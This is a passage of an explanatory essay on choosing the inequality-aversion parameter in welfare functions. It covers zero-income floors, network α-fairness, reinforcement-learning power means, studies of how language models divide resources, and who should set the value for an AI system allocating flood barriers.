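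These numbers come from one assumed distribution of wages and one assumed utility function, so the 63rd percentile is not a prediction for any real country. But because taxes change gradually with γ, a government that sets γ at 0.5 when it should be 0.6 will get them only slightly wrong. An equally small error could reverse a choice between Policies A and B.

### Incomes close to zero

At η = 1 or above, a single zero income makes total welfare minus infinity, so two policies that each leave one person with no income cannot be compared, however much they differ for everyone else. Analysts usually replace zeros and very low incomes with a small positive floor, and the level of that floor can decide the ranking.

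Suppose Policy F gives three people incomes of 0, 40,000 and 60,000, and Policy G gives them 2,000, 25,000 and 40,000. One analyst raises any income below 100 to 100, and another uses a floor of 1,000, but neither floor affects Policy G.

| Equally distributed equivalent | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy F, floor of 100 | 23,000 | 6,210 | 299 |
| Policy F, floor of 1,000 | 25,200 | 13,390 | 2,880 |
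| Policy G | 18,000 | 12,600 | 5,310 |

At η = 1, the ranking reverses at a floor of 833, so the first analyst recommends G and the second recommends F, though they agree about the incomes and η. With either analyst's floor, F is better at η = 0.5 and G is better at η = 2. The floor at which the ranking reverses depends on η, and testing a range of η with one fixed floor will not reveal that floor.

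Leaving out the person with no income does not solve the problem, because it has the same effect as assuming they have the equally distributed equivalent of everyone else's incomes. In Policy F at η = 1, that would treat someone with nothing as if they had about 49,000.

Large populations reduce the problem at some values of η but not at others. If everyone in a population of a million has 30,000 except one person, whose income the analyst has set at a floor of 1, that person lowers the equally distributed equivalent by about 0.3 at η = 1. The equivalent falls to about 29,100 at η = 2 and to about 1,000 at η = 3. In data on individuals, a value of 3 can therefore make the result depend almost entirely on one doubtful entry, even though it may seem only slightly more egalitarian than 2 in a survey of five income groups.

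More than one person will usually report no income, so the floor matters even at η = 1. If 1 percent of the population is at the floor and everyone else has 30,000, the equivalent is about 27,100 with a floor of 1 and 29,000 with a floor of 1,000. This 7 percent gap is enough to reverse many comparisons between countries. Better data could narrow it. Some people with no recorded income are living on savings or a partner's earnings, and measuring what they consume would be better than guessing a floor.

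The same difficulty arises with well-being, because the zero point has to be below the lowest consumption in the data. The $500 that Adler and colleagues chose meets this requirement because RICE contains only regional averages. They support the figure by citing World Bank poverty lines, but someone living on one of those lines, $1.25 a day, consumes about $456 a year. In a model with individual people, that person would be below zero, and the analyst would have to lower the zero point for everyone or set a minimum for the well-being of the people the function is supposed to prioritize.

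## How machine-learning systems set the same parameter

Network engineers who allocate bandwidth use the isoelastic function under another name, and so do researchers who train AI systems on behalf of several people. The designer usually picks the parameter, sometimes choosing a value because it makes the engineering easier. Researchers have also tried asking managers, learning the value from past decisions, and computing a few policies so that at least one does well at any given value.

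### α-fairness in networks

In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (2000), Mo and Walrand proposed a fair way to divide a network's capacity that the sending computers could follow without help from the routers. Their rule chooses the transmission rates that maximise the isoelastic function, with α in place of η. At α = 1 it gives "proportional fairness", which Frank Kelly had proposed a few years earlier. As α grows, it approaches max-min fairness, in which no connection can speed up without slowing another that is no faster.

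Suppose two links in a row can each carry 10 megabits per second. One long connection uses both links, and each link also carries one short connection. Giving the long connection an extra megabit takes one from each short connection. This is a leaky bucket with a 50 percent leak, because the short connections lose two megabits in total for each one the long connection gains.

| α | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
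|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| without limit | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Mo and Walrand call the fair division of such a network "a matter of controversy" and do not pick a value for α, but practical problems narrowed the choice. At α = 1, each sender has a fixed target for the number of its own packets waiting in the network's queues. When α is above 1, slower connections must keep more packets waiting than faster ones, and the varying queues make the method hard to implement. Mo and Walrand describe their algorithm for this case as more theoretical than practical.

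They therefore simulated the version with α = 1. Five connections had throughputs between 3,479 and 4,373, compared with 2,159 to 6,723 under TCP Reno, an existing protocol. The throughputs were much more equal, but this is not evidence for α = 1 over other values, because all five connections shared a single bottleneck, where every strictly concave function leads to equal rates.

Under the rule, the designer can also give connections different weights. In another simulation, a connection with nine times the weight of another got eight times the throughput. A designer can therefore create large inequalities without changing α.

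### Power means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good outcomes. When the system's decisions affect several people, each with their own reward function, the designer has to combine their rewards into one score. Designers often use the power mean, or p-mean, which is the equally distributed equivalent with 1 − η written as p. The inputs are usually utilities instead of incomes, so the matching parameter is γ, and p = 1 − γ. The utilitarian average has p = 1 and γ = 0. "Nash welfare", which ranks outcomes by the product of utilities, has p = 0 and γ = 1. "Egalitarian welfare", which depends only on the worst-off person's utility, is the limit as p goes to −∞ and γ goes to ∞.

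For example, suppose a developer is training a language model on ratings from two groups of users who like different answers. One style of answer scores 9 with the first group and 2 with the second, and another scores 6 and 4. The first style is better at γ = 0 and the second at γ = 1, and the ranking switches at about γ = 0.43.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, observe that much existing work takes p as given. They cite methods that use Nash welfare, α-fairness or egalitarian welfare to train language models on conflicting preferences. Outside training, *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses power means to search for voting rules that produce high social welfare.

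*GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants, scores a conversation by √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is a welfare score for the assistant, so γ is 1. The paper justifies this choice by a set of axioms and by ease of optimization. One axiom is that the user and the assistant count symmetrically, which is true at every γ. Another is that the combined score can't rise while either side's welfare stays at zero, which is true at every γ of 1 or more. Neither axiom singles out 1, so the choice must rest on something else, such as convenience in training.

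The zero-point problem also applies to rewards. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers has no natural zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. If the developer in the example adds 10 to every score, the first style scores 19 and 12, and the second scores 16 and 14. At γ = 1 the first style now wins, with a product of 228 against 224, although nobody's preferences have changed.

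*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which values of the exponent p a designer can use, under standard conditions on the ranking. If gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not, the designer can use only the sum. If levels are also comparable but there is no meaningful zero, the designer can also use the minimum or the maximum. Intermediate values of p require utilities with a meaningful zero, so that one person can be said to have twice as much as another. If a developer picks p = 0 for rewards without a meaningful zero, the ranking depends on an arbitrary constant.

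### Asking managers at LinkedIn

LinkedIn made an early attempt to measure the parameter for a computer system. The social network tests new features by showing them to some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. These A/B tests normally report averages, which can hide that a feature helps heavy users and drives others away. In *Fairness Through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) added to the averages the Atkinson index of measures such as visits (sessions) per member.

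One recommended way to set the parameter is to run choice experiments with decision makers. In one example, the respondent is the chief executive of a company that expects 1 million sessions a week, 95 percent of them from half the users and 5 percent from the other half. Engineers can change the split to 70/30, but the total will fall, "perhaps only 900,000, but we are not sure". The respondent gives the lowest total they would accept for the 70/30 split.

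The calculation finds the value of η at which the two situations have the same equally distributed equivalent. The parameter is η because sessions are more like income than well-being. At η = 1, the equivalent is proportional to the total times the square root of the product of the two shares. The lowest acceptable total is then 1,000,000 × √(0.95 × 0.05) / √(0.70 × 0.30), or about 476,000. The other rows are calculated the same way.

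| Lowest acceptable total | η |
|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0.22 |
| 749,000 | 0.5 |
| 476,000 | 1 |
| 226,000 | 2 |
| 167,000 | without limit |

Below about 167,000 sessions, even the less active half would be worse off than before. The wording probably lowers the answers, because it mentions 900,000 before respondents give a number. A respondent who answers 900,000 has an implied η of 0.22, close to the low estimates from leaky-bucket experiments.

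The method measures the values of the people who run the site. It does not measure how many sessions members would give up for a more equal distribution, or whether they care about equality of sessions. A member who visits less often because they have found a job may be better off than one who visits every day.

Once η is set, Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1 percent of all sessions. This is accurate only when inequality is low. At a 95/5 split and η = 0.5, the index is already 0.28, so a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 1.4 percent of sessions.

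The result also depends on whom the test includes. Suppose a feature is available only to moderate and heavy users and helps only the moderate ones. Inequality falls among the users tested but probably rises across the site, because the least active members fall further behind. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect on all members.

Each month, a team at LinkedIn picked out the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and discussed them with the people who ran them, rather than maximising the equally distributed equivalent automatically. One feature promotion had no effect on average but made engagement more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled it. Notifying job seekers within minutes of a new posting reduced inequality, partly because poorly connected members were less likely to hear about jobs from people they knew. In a process like this, η affects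 which experiments get attention, but people make the decisions.

### Learning the value from past decisions

Later work tried to avoid the hypothetical question. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm could recover p from a policymaker's past decisions. If one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 and 1, a utilitarian chooses the first and an egalitarian the second. Enough choices of this kind should reveal the policymaker's p.

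The algorithm needs the utility of every affected person under each option and the policymaker's judgements, given either as a welfare score for each option or as choices between pairs of options. It then searches for the p that best fits those judgements. If some people may count for more than others, it also has to estimate people's weights.

For choices between pairs, Pardeshi and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Let d be the number of people and n the number of choices, and suppose everyone's weight is known. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted p makes wrong predictions at a rate no more than

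16 · √[ (2(log₂ d + 1)·ln(n + 1) + ln(8/δ)) / n ]

above that of the best possible p. The number of people matters because the ranking of two options can switch more than once as p changes, and a larger population allows more switches.

The guarantee is weak in practice. For 100 people and 95 percent confidence, keeping the extra error below 10 percentage points takes about 6 million choices. If the weights are unknown, the corresponding formula gives about 3 billion. These are worst-case figures, and real decisions may require far fewer. If a quarter of the recorded choices are wrong at random, the algorithm needs about four times as many, and if 40 percent are wrong, about 25 times as many. If the data are welfare scores instead of choices and the weights are known, the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of people, but few policymakers give their decisions numerical scores.

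The guarantee also applies only to predictions, not to the value of p. An official who prefers Policy B to both A and C in the previous section's example reveals only that η is between 0.70 and 3.32. Seeing the same choices a thousand times would not narrow that range. An algorithm could predict this official's routine decisions perfectly and still give bad advice about an unfamiliar one.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method on data from an American charity that delivers donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued sending a donation to each possible recipient. Pardeshi and colleagues then chose a value of p, generated artificial judgements from it as noisy scores or choices, and checked whether the algorithm could recover p. They used p = 2.72 for scores, which corresponds to a γ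 of −1.72 and so favours the better off, and p = −1.62 for choices, a γ of 2.62. The fitted p varied more for choices, perhaps because changes in p affect choices less when p is negative. The tests show that the algorithm can work, but they do not estimate any real decision maker's γ.

If p were fitted to an official's real decisions, the official's mistaken beliefs about a policy's effects would distort it, just as they distort inverse-optimum estimates, and a system that copied the official would repeat the mistakes. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of people's utilities are never completely accurate, and leave that problem to future work.

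### A few policies that cover every value

Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies, which they call a portfolio, rather than trying to find the right p. The portfolio contains a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1, and so for every γ from zero upwards. A decision maker can then compare a few concrete options.

The designer first chooses a guarantee, such as 90 percent. For every p, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve at least 90 percent of the highest possible p-mean. In the three-policy example from the previous section, Policy B is never more than 12.5 percent below the best, so B alone meets a guarantee of 87.5 percent. Adding Policy A raises the guarantee to about 91 percent, because the largest remaining shortfall is at very high η, where B scores 20 and C scores 22.

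The algorithm starts with a γ so high that its best policy is also good enough for every higher value. With 12 groups and a guarantee of 90 percent, that γ is about 25, because the worst-off group's reward is then always at least 90 percent of the p-mean. The algorithm then lowers γ until it can no longer verify that this policy meets the guarantee, adds the best policy for the new value, and repeats until γ reaches zero.

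The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/f), where f is the guaranteed fraction and κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. Raising the guarantee from 80 to 90 percent roughly doubles this limit. The formula does not include the number of people affected.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a health programme in India run by the charity ARMMAN, which sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can telephone only some of them each week, and a policy decides whom to call. The reward functions give priority to different groups, such as older or less educated women. For each portfolio, the table shows the score as a fraction of the best possible score, at the value of p where that fraction is lowest.

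| Number of policies | Health calls | Aid after a simulated disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 1.000 | (not needed) |

For the health calls, a single policy comes within 8 percent of the best at every value, so disagreement about γ matters much less than in the disaster case. In a third test, with a simulated taxi, three policies achieved 0.97 but eight achieved 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in training. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy for each p it tries, which reinforcement learning often cannot do.

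Finding even a small portfolio can also take a lot of computation. Finding the seven health policies required solving 69 optimization problems. A simpler procedure that solved only seven achieved 0.990, which is probably good enough for most purposes.

A portfolio can make choosing γ easier, but someone still has to choose a policy, and different women may get calls under two policies with almost the same score.

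### How language models divide resources

A general-purpose language model may have no explicit welfare function, but it can still show inequality aversion in how it divides things. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign questions and mathematics problems to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Each recipient's "welfare" was the number of tasks it received. Giving the tasks to the most capable recipients produced more correct answers for the cost but left others with little to do.

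Shi and colleagues scored each model by multiplying the return on cost by one minus the Gini index of the tasks. They also tested simple rules.

| Allocator | One minus Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest score of the 20) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of the 20) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest score of the 20) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
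| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism. Every model did allocate tasks less equally than random choice. But a successful utilitarian would have achieved a much higher return, and even the best model's return was little more than half that of the efficient rule. Grok 4's allocation was both less equal and less productive than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks, so no degree of inequality aversion explains it. The results seem to reflect poor allocation as well as low aversion to inequality.

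Limiting the length of a model's output made its allocations more unequal, while adding threats or temptations to the prompt made them more equal. A single η for each model would therefore be misleading, as it is for people whose answers depend on how a survey is worded.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people. In one problem, people chose the only perfectly equal allocation in 32.6 percent of responses, more often than any other. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In two other problems, the models still ignored the equal allocation after the researchers made the alternatives much more unequal. This is better evidence of low inequality aversion than the task experiment because it has a human comparison, but it gives only an upper limit on η.

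These studies treat the model as an outside planner. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) instead gives it a stake in the division and compares its answers with people's answers to the same problems. The distinction matters for an AI agent that negotiates on a user's behalf, because people become much less impartial once they know their own position.

Economists usually describe inequality aversion in such cases with a different formula, from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It starts with a person's payoff and subtracts one amount for having less than others (envy) and another for having more (guilt). *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated both for Gemma, one of Google's open models, in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The envy parameter was 0.454 and the guilt parameter 0.542, whereas in people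 envy is usually stronger. The envy estimate is doubtful because, in the standard formula, it implies that Gemma should refuse any offer below about 24 percent of the money, yet the model accepted any positive offer. In any case, neither number can be converted into η, which describes an impartial observer.

Another experiment, in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), measured a willingness to punish that no isoelastic function can represent. Five models judged how one player had split $30 with another. A model could accept the split and keep a $10 reward, or pay part of the reward to eliminate the first player's earnings. DeepSeek-V3 punished most often and most consistently. Punishment leaves the model and the first player with less money and nobody with more, so an observer with any η would reject it.

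Developers have since released successors to the models in the 2025 studies, so the numbers from those studies may not apply to current systems. A more lasting question is whether a model's answers to such tests predict its behavior in other situations. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, examined this by giving language models 24 personas, each with its own priorities. The models completed 15 standard tests of preferences and played three games in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, including one in which players share a resource they can exhaust.

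Abels and colleagues used the choices in each game to estimate how much weight a model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They allowed for short-sighted planning, repetition of earlier moves and random mistakes, since any of these could make a model look more selfish or more generous than it is. The preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The personas mostly shifted the estimates in the intended direction, with exceptions that varied by model and game. A developer who wants to know how an agent will treat inequality in a particular job should therefore test it on decisions like the ones it will face, because its answers to a questionnaire may not reliably predict its behaviour.

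## Who should choose the value for an AI system

Suppose a city agency has a fixed yearly budget for flood barriers and uses an AI system to decide which homes get them. The system estimates how much money a barrier would save each household, multiplies that amount by a weight that falls as income rises, and picks the homes with the highest weighted savings. Every barrier costs the same, and the agency has enough money left for a barrier at one of three homes.

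| Household | Income | Yearly saving from a barrier | Gets the barrier when η is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | £8,000 | £50 | above 1.83 |
| Middle | £25,000 | £400 | between 1.14 and 1.83 |
| Richest | £80,000 | £1,500 | below 1.14 |

The barrier goes to the richest household if η is 0.34, the value from Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment. It goes to the middle household if η is 1.3, the British government's value, and to the poorest if η is 2. Each value has respectable support, so somebody needs the authority to choose between them.

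### Developers, officials, legislators and experts

The developer's engineers know best how the parameter interacts with the rest of the software. They can see, for example, that a floor on recorded incomes matters more at η = 2 than at η = 1. But nobody in the city elected them, and if the company sells the same system to fifty cities, one engineering decision affects all fifty. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes AI labs that define appropriate behaviour for a global audience as exercising "private, unaccountable sovereignty".

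A city's freedom to change the developer's default setting helps only if officials understand the setting and think to look at it. OpenAI, in *Collective alignment* (2025), acknowledges that a model's defaults are powerful. A safer system would have no default and would not run until the city entered a value. Saint-Jacques and colleagues designed a choice experiment in which the respondent plays a chief executive. It suits a company deciding about its own website better than an agency spending public money.

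The agency's officials know the cases, including which households with low recorded incomes have large savings, but they also have their own interests. They have a reason to choose a low η if the city judges the agency by total damage prevented, and a high one if the agency is being criticised for neglecting poor districts. Fixing η before applications arrive would stop officials from picking the value that funds the homes they already favour, but they could still pick one that helps them meet their targets.

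An elected council has a better claim, because it already decides who pays local taxes and voters can replace it. However, politicians often agree on a law because its wording is vague. A member who favours an η of 0.5 and one who favours 2 can both vote for "due regard to need", but the software needs a number. The council could get one without debating exponents by voting on whether saving £50 for a household on £8,000 matters more than saving £400 for one on £25,000. A few such votes would confine η to a narrow range.

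Ethics experts would probably make fewer errors of reasoning than the council. For example, they would notice if the agency had counted the falling value of extra money twice. But experts disagree about whether the worse off should get any priority, so whoever appoints a panel of them has a large influence on its answer. Experts are more useful for checking that the value the council chooses has the consequences its members expect.

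### The public's median answer

Layard and Oparina say that how much weight to give the worse off is an ethical question with no scientific answer. They nevertheless adopt the median response to their survey, partly because this fits the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive.

If everybody prefers values closer to their own, the median beats any other value in a two-way vote. Everybody at or below the median votes against a higher value, and a lower value fails for the same reason. The median is also hard to manipulate. A respondent who wants an η of 2 can raise the mean by answering 50, but if the median is below 2, answering 50 instead of 2 does not change it.

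None of this shows that the median is right. If 51 percent of residents decided that losses to poor households matter less than losses to rich ones, the median would be negative, and poor households would have as good a complaint as before. Defenders of the median can reply that a city may be entitled to follow its majority even when the majority is mistaken, as it does with taxes. This is a reasonable claim about authority, but it does not support Layard and Oparina's stronger description of their weights as "ethically grounded".

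The argument from authority also supports a vote better than it supports a survey. Layard and Oparina's respondents spent about ten minutes on the section without hearing the case for other answers, and a researcher has to decide whether to count the fifth who said the questions made no sense. Someone must also decide which public to ask. Layard and Oparina found no significant differences between the four nations of the UK and conclude that one set of weights can serve the whole country. But older respondents gave lower answers than younger ones, so a town with many retired people might have a lower median than the UK as a whole.

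People can also give the same survey answer for different reasons. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) distinguishes the problems of combining people's interests, designing a voting rule and combining moral judgements. A rich homeowner who wants a barrier and a utilitarian who thinks income makes no difference to the harm of a flood might both answer zero. Taking the median counts both answers equally, though only the utilitarian's is a moral judgement. For these reasons, a survey seems better as evidence for the council's decision than as a replacement for it.

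### The people affected

Households at risk of flooding have the most at stake. They also know things outsiders may miss, such as how long a family without savings goes without a cooker after a flood. But applicants know which value of η would get them a barrier, and self-interest strongly affects answers about redistribution. One remedy is to ask applicants before they know their own position.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different densities, with help from an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the players in the sparsest fields or maximize the total harvest by helping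 those in the densest. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

Participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged more often. In the two largest studies, the odds of this choice were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as among participants who knew their field. The veil also made choices more stable. In the second study, some participants chose to help the disadvantaged, received that help, and then learned that they would have a rich field in another round. In this group, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field.

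Fear of ending up with a bad field seems to explain little of what participants chose behind the veil. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in these choices, while unprompted references to fairness accounted for 51 percent. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they made on other grounds.

The experiment does not yield a value of η because it offered only two principles, equivalent to an η of zero and an infinite η. If the assistant could add one tree to a harvest of 10 or three to a harvest of 60, everyone with an η above about 0.6 would make the same choice, to help the poorer player. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the verbal descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", they found no significant effect of the veil. A numerical value of η would probably mean even less to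 participants, so a city that consulted residents this way would have to describe the options in words, and the wording might influence the result.

The veil of ignorance also does not specify how people behind it should choose. Buchak's *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* quotes Harsanyi's remark that the veil is useful only with a satisfactory decision rule. Harsanyi's rule leads to summing utilities, and Rawls's to giving priority to the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform the choice of principle but cannot settle it.

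### Letting the system find the answer

The system could infer η from the agency's past grants, which were real decisions by officials who knew the cases. But if those officials neglected a poor district because its residents rarely complained, the system would learn a low η and neglect the district more consistently. Del Campo and colleagues note that values inferred from policy may also reflect distrust if voters think their government is corrupt. Whoever selects the past decisions also partly chooses η. It would be safer to show officials the η implied by their grants and ask whether they would defend it.

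In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a system to win votes. In their game, one player received 10 coins a round and three others received between 2 and 10 each. Players could keep their coins or invest them in a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a referee divided it. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI referee to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to use again.

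| Rival to the AI's rule | Share voting for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins invested | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained for about an hour | 62.4% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they invested, which helped those who started with less. It paid almost nothing to anyone who invested less than about half. No value of η describes a rule that depends on contributions, so if voters want that kind of rule, they cannot express their view by choosing the best η.

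Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training on votes could let a majority exploit a minority. The richest player in their game had some protection, because that player could stop investing and leave everyone with less. This soon happened under the rule trained on self-interested players, which paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The poorest flood victims lack this protection because they have nothing to withhold. If 60 percent of applicants had middle incomes, a system could win every vote by giving all the barriers to them.

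Even here, people made the main ethical decision when they chose majority support as the objective. Koster and colleagues present the method as a research tool for designing policies, not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work that uses machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

### Public input in practice

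AI developers have begun to ask the public how their models should behave, though they usually ask about principles rather than numerical weights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on principles drawn from public statements. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the model was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks, so public input need not make a system less capable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a step towards more democratic alignment, but notes that the chosen principles also govern how the model responds to users who rejected them.

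Four researchers still had to turn the public's statements into training material for Collective Constitutional AI. In OpenAI's exercise, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Its staff adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. Participants had also judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, and a city that wants to set η has to ask about such trade-offs.

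In an earlier exercise in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans about the risks of AI. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, according to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*. That gave the public much less power than an agreement to adopt the results would have.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should have a say in a system's objectives and design as well as its data. For the flood agency, this would mean asking the public whether the weights should be based on income before asking about η. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) warns that choosing the jury, the questions and the voting rule also involves ethical decisions, and that a process that looks democratic can hide an unrepresentative result.

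### Combining different values

A fair consultation may still end in disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* suggests that developers could personalise a model's answers, but the agency cannot do this with a shared budget. If half the public wants an η of 0.5 and half wants 2, the agency has to combine them into one value.

When one household's income is ten times another's, the first group weights a pound for the poorer household 3.2 times as heavily as a pound for the richer, and the second group weights it 100 times as heavily. Averaging the two groups' parameters gives 1.25, which implies a weight ratio of about 18. Averaging their weight ratios instead gives about 52. A barrier saves the richest household 30 times as much as the poorest, so the richest household's weighted saving is larger than the poorest's under the first average and smaller under the second.

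The average of the weights also depends on whose weight the analyst sets at 1. If it is the richest household's, the ratio is 52. If it is the poorest household's, the two groups give the richest weights of 0.316 and 0.01, which average 0.163, and the ratio is about 6. This choice changes which household gets the barrier, even though nobody's views have changed.

| Method of combining 0.5 and 2 | Poorest household's weight relative to the richest's | Who gets the barrier |
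|---|---|---|
| Average the parameters | 18 | Middle |
| Average the weights, with the richest household's set at 1 | 52 | Poorest |
| Average the weights, with the poorest household's set at 1 | 6 | Richest |
| Median, after one more person chooses 0.5 | 3.2 | Richest |
| Median, after one more person chooses 2 | 100 | Poorest |

Averaging the parameters is the same as taking the geometric mean of the weights, √(3.16 × 100), and the result does not depend on the reference household. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) gives a justification for geometric averages in a related problem, where people disagree about how much to discount the future.

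Taking an ordinary average of people's weights can produce a function that no member of the group holds. With the richer household's weight set at 1, the combined η is 1.4 when incomes differ twofold, 1.7 when they differ tenfold and 1.85 when they differ a hundredfold, although each person wanted a constant value. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) describes a similar effect. If people each discount at a different constant rate, a group that averages their discount functions can reverse its ranking of two future rewards when both are delayed by the same amount.

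The same problem arises for one official who is unsure which value is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method that scores each option under each moral theory, multiplies each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and adds the results. The scores must be on a common scale, and they use utilitarianism and prioritarianism to show why there may not be one. Prioritarianism could be utilitarianism with more concern for the worse off, or utilitarianism with less concern for the better off. In the flood case, setting the richest household's weight at 1 matches the first description, and setting the poorest household's weight at 1 matches the second.

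When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that they vary equally across the options. With equal confidence in η = 0.5 and η = 2, this method selects the middle of the three households. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule, under which an option gains a point for each option ranked below it and loses one for each ranked above. The three households tie under this rule because the two values of η rank them in opposite orders.

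Averaging weights can also give an unlikely value too much influence. If an official is 95 percent confident in 0.5 and 5 percent confident in 2, and one household has ten times the income of another, the poorer household gets an average weight of 8 when the richer household's weight is set at 1. More than half of that 8 comes from the unlikely value. Critics call this fanaticism, and Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) argue that it defeats the democratic purpose of taking several ethical views into account. Averaging the parameters with the same probabilities gives the poorer household a weight of only 3.8.

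Adler considers a much more cautious rule for combining the moral judgements of well-informed, impartial advisers. If the advisers might hold any possible ranking, the only method that meets a few plausible conditions is to follow the judgements they all share. People who favour 0.5 and people who favour 2 agree that the poorest household should come before the richest if a barrier would save the richest less than 3.2 times as much as the poorest, and that the richest should come first if it would save them more than 100 times as much. At 30 times, they disagree, so the rule gives no ranking. The agency still has to give the barrier to somebody, so it needs another procedure, such as a council vote or a lottery.

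### What changes when software applies the value

An official who allocates barriers by hand also applies some degree of inequality aversion, perhaps without realising it. Software applies one value to every case, so a small error can affect everybody in a group. Suppose a barrier would save £100 for each of 1,000 households on £16,000 and £200 for each of 1,000 households on £32,000, and the budget covers 1,000 barriers. At η = 0.99 the richer group gets every barrier, and at η = 1.01 the poorer group does. If forty officials shared the work and their values varied around 1, each group would get about half.

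The officials' inconsistency is also a defect, because a household's result would depend on which official handled its file. A lottery among households with nearly equal scores would spread the barriers without that arbitrariness. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) finds that priority algorithms can create stark disparities when resources are very scarce. It notes that lotteries offer a stronger form of procedural fairness but may be unacceptable when some people have much greater needs. Limiting the lottery to near-ties largely avoids that objection.

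Optimisation also makes bad data more harmful. Because the system selects for the highest weighted savings, it tends to pick households whose incomes are recorded too low. If a household on £32,000 appears in the data with £8,000, its weight is twice what it should be at η = 0.5 and 16 times what it should be at η = 2. An official might notice an expensive car outside, but the software can use that information only if someone has entered it.

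Some cases will be unlike any in the surveys used to choose η. At η = 2, a household with a recorded income of £500 has 256 times the weight of one on £8,000, so the formula would rank saving the poorer household 20 pence a year above saving the other £50 a year. Few people who endorse an η of 2 for ordinary incomes would accept that. The agency could set a range of incomes within which the formula applies and have an official decide cases outside it.

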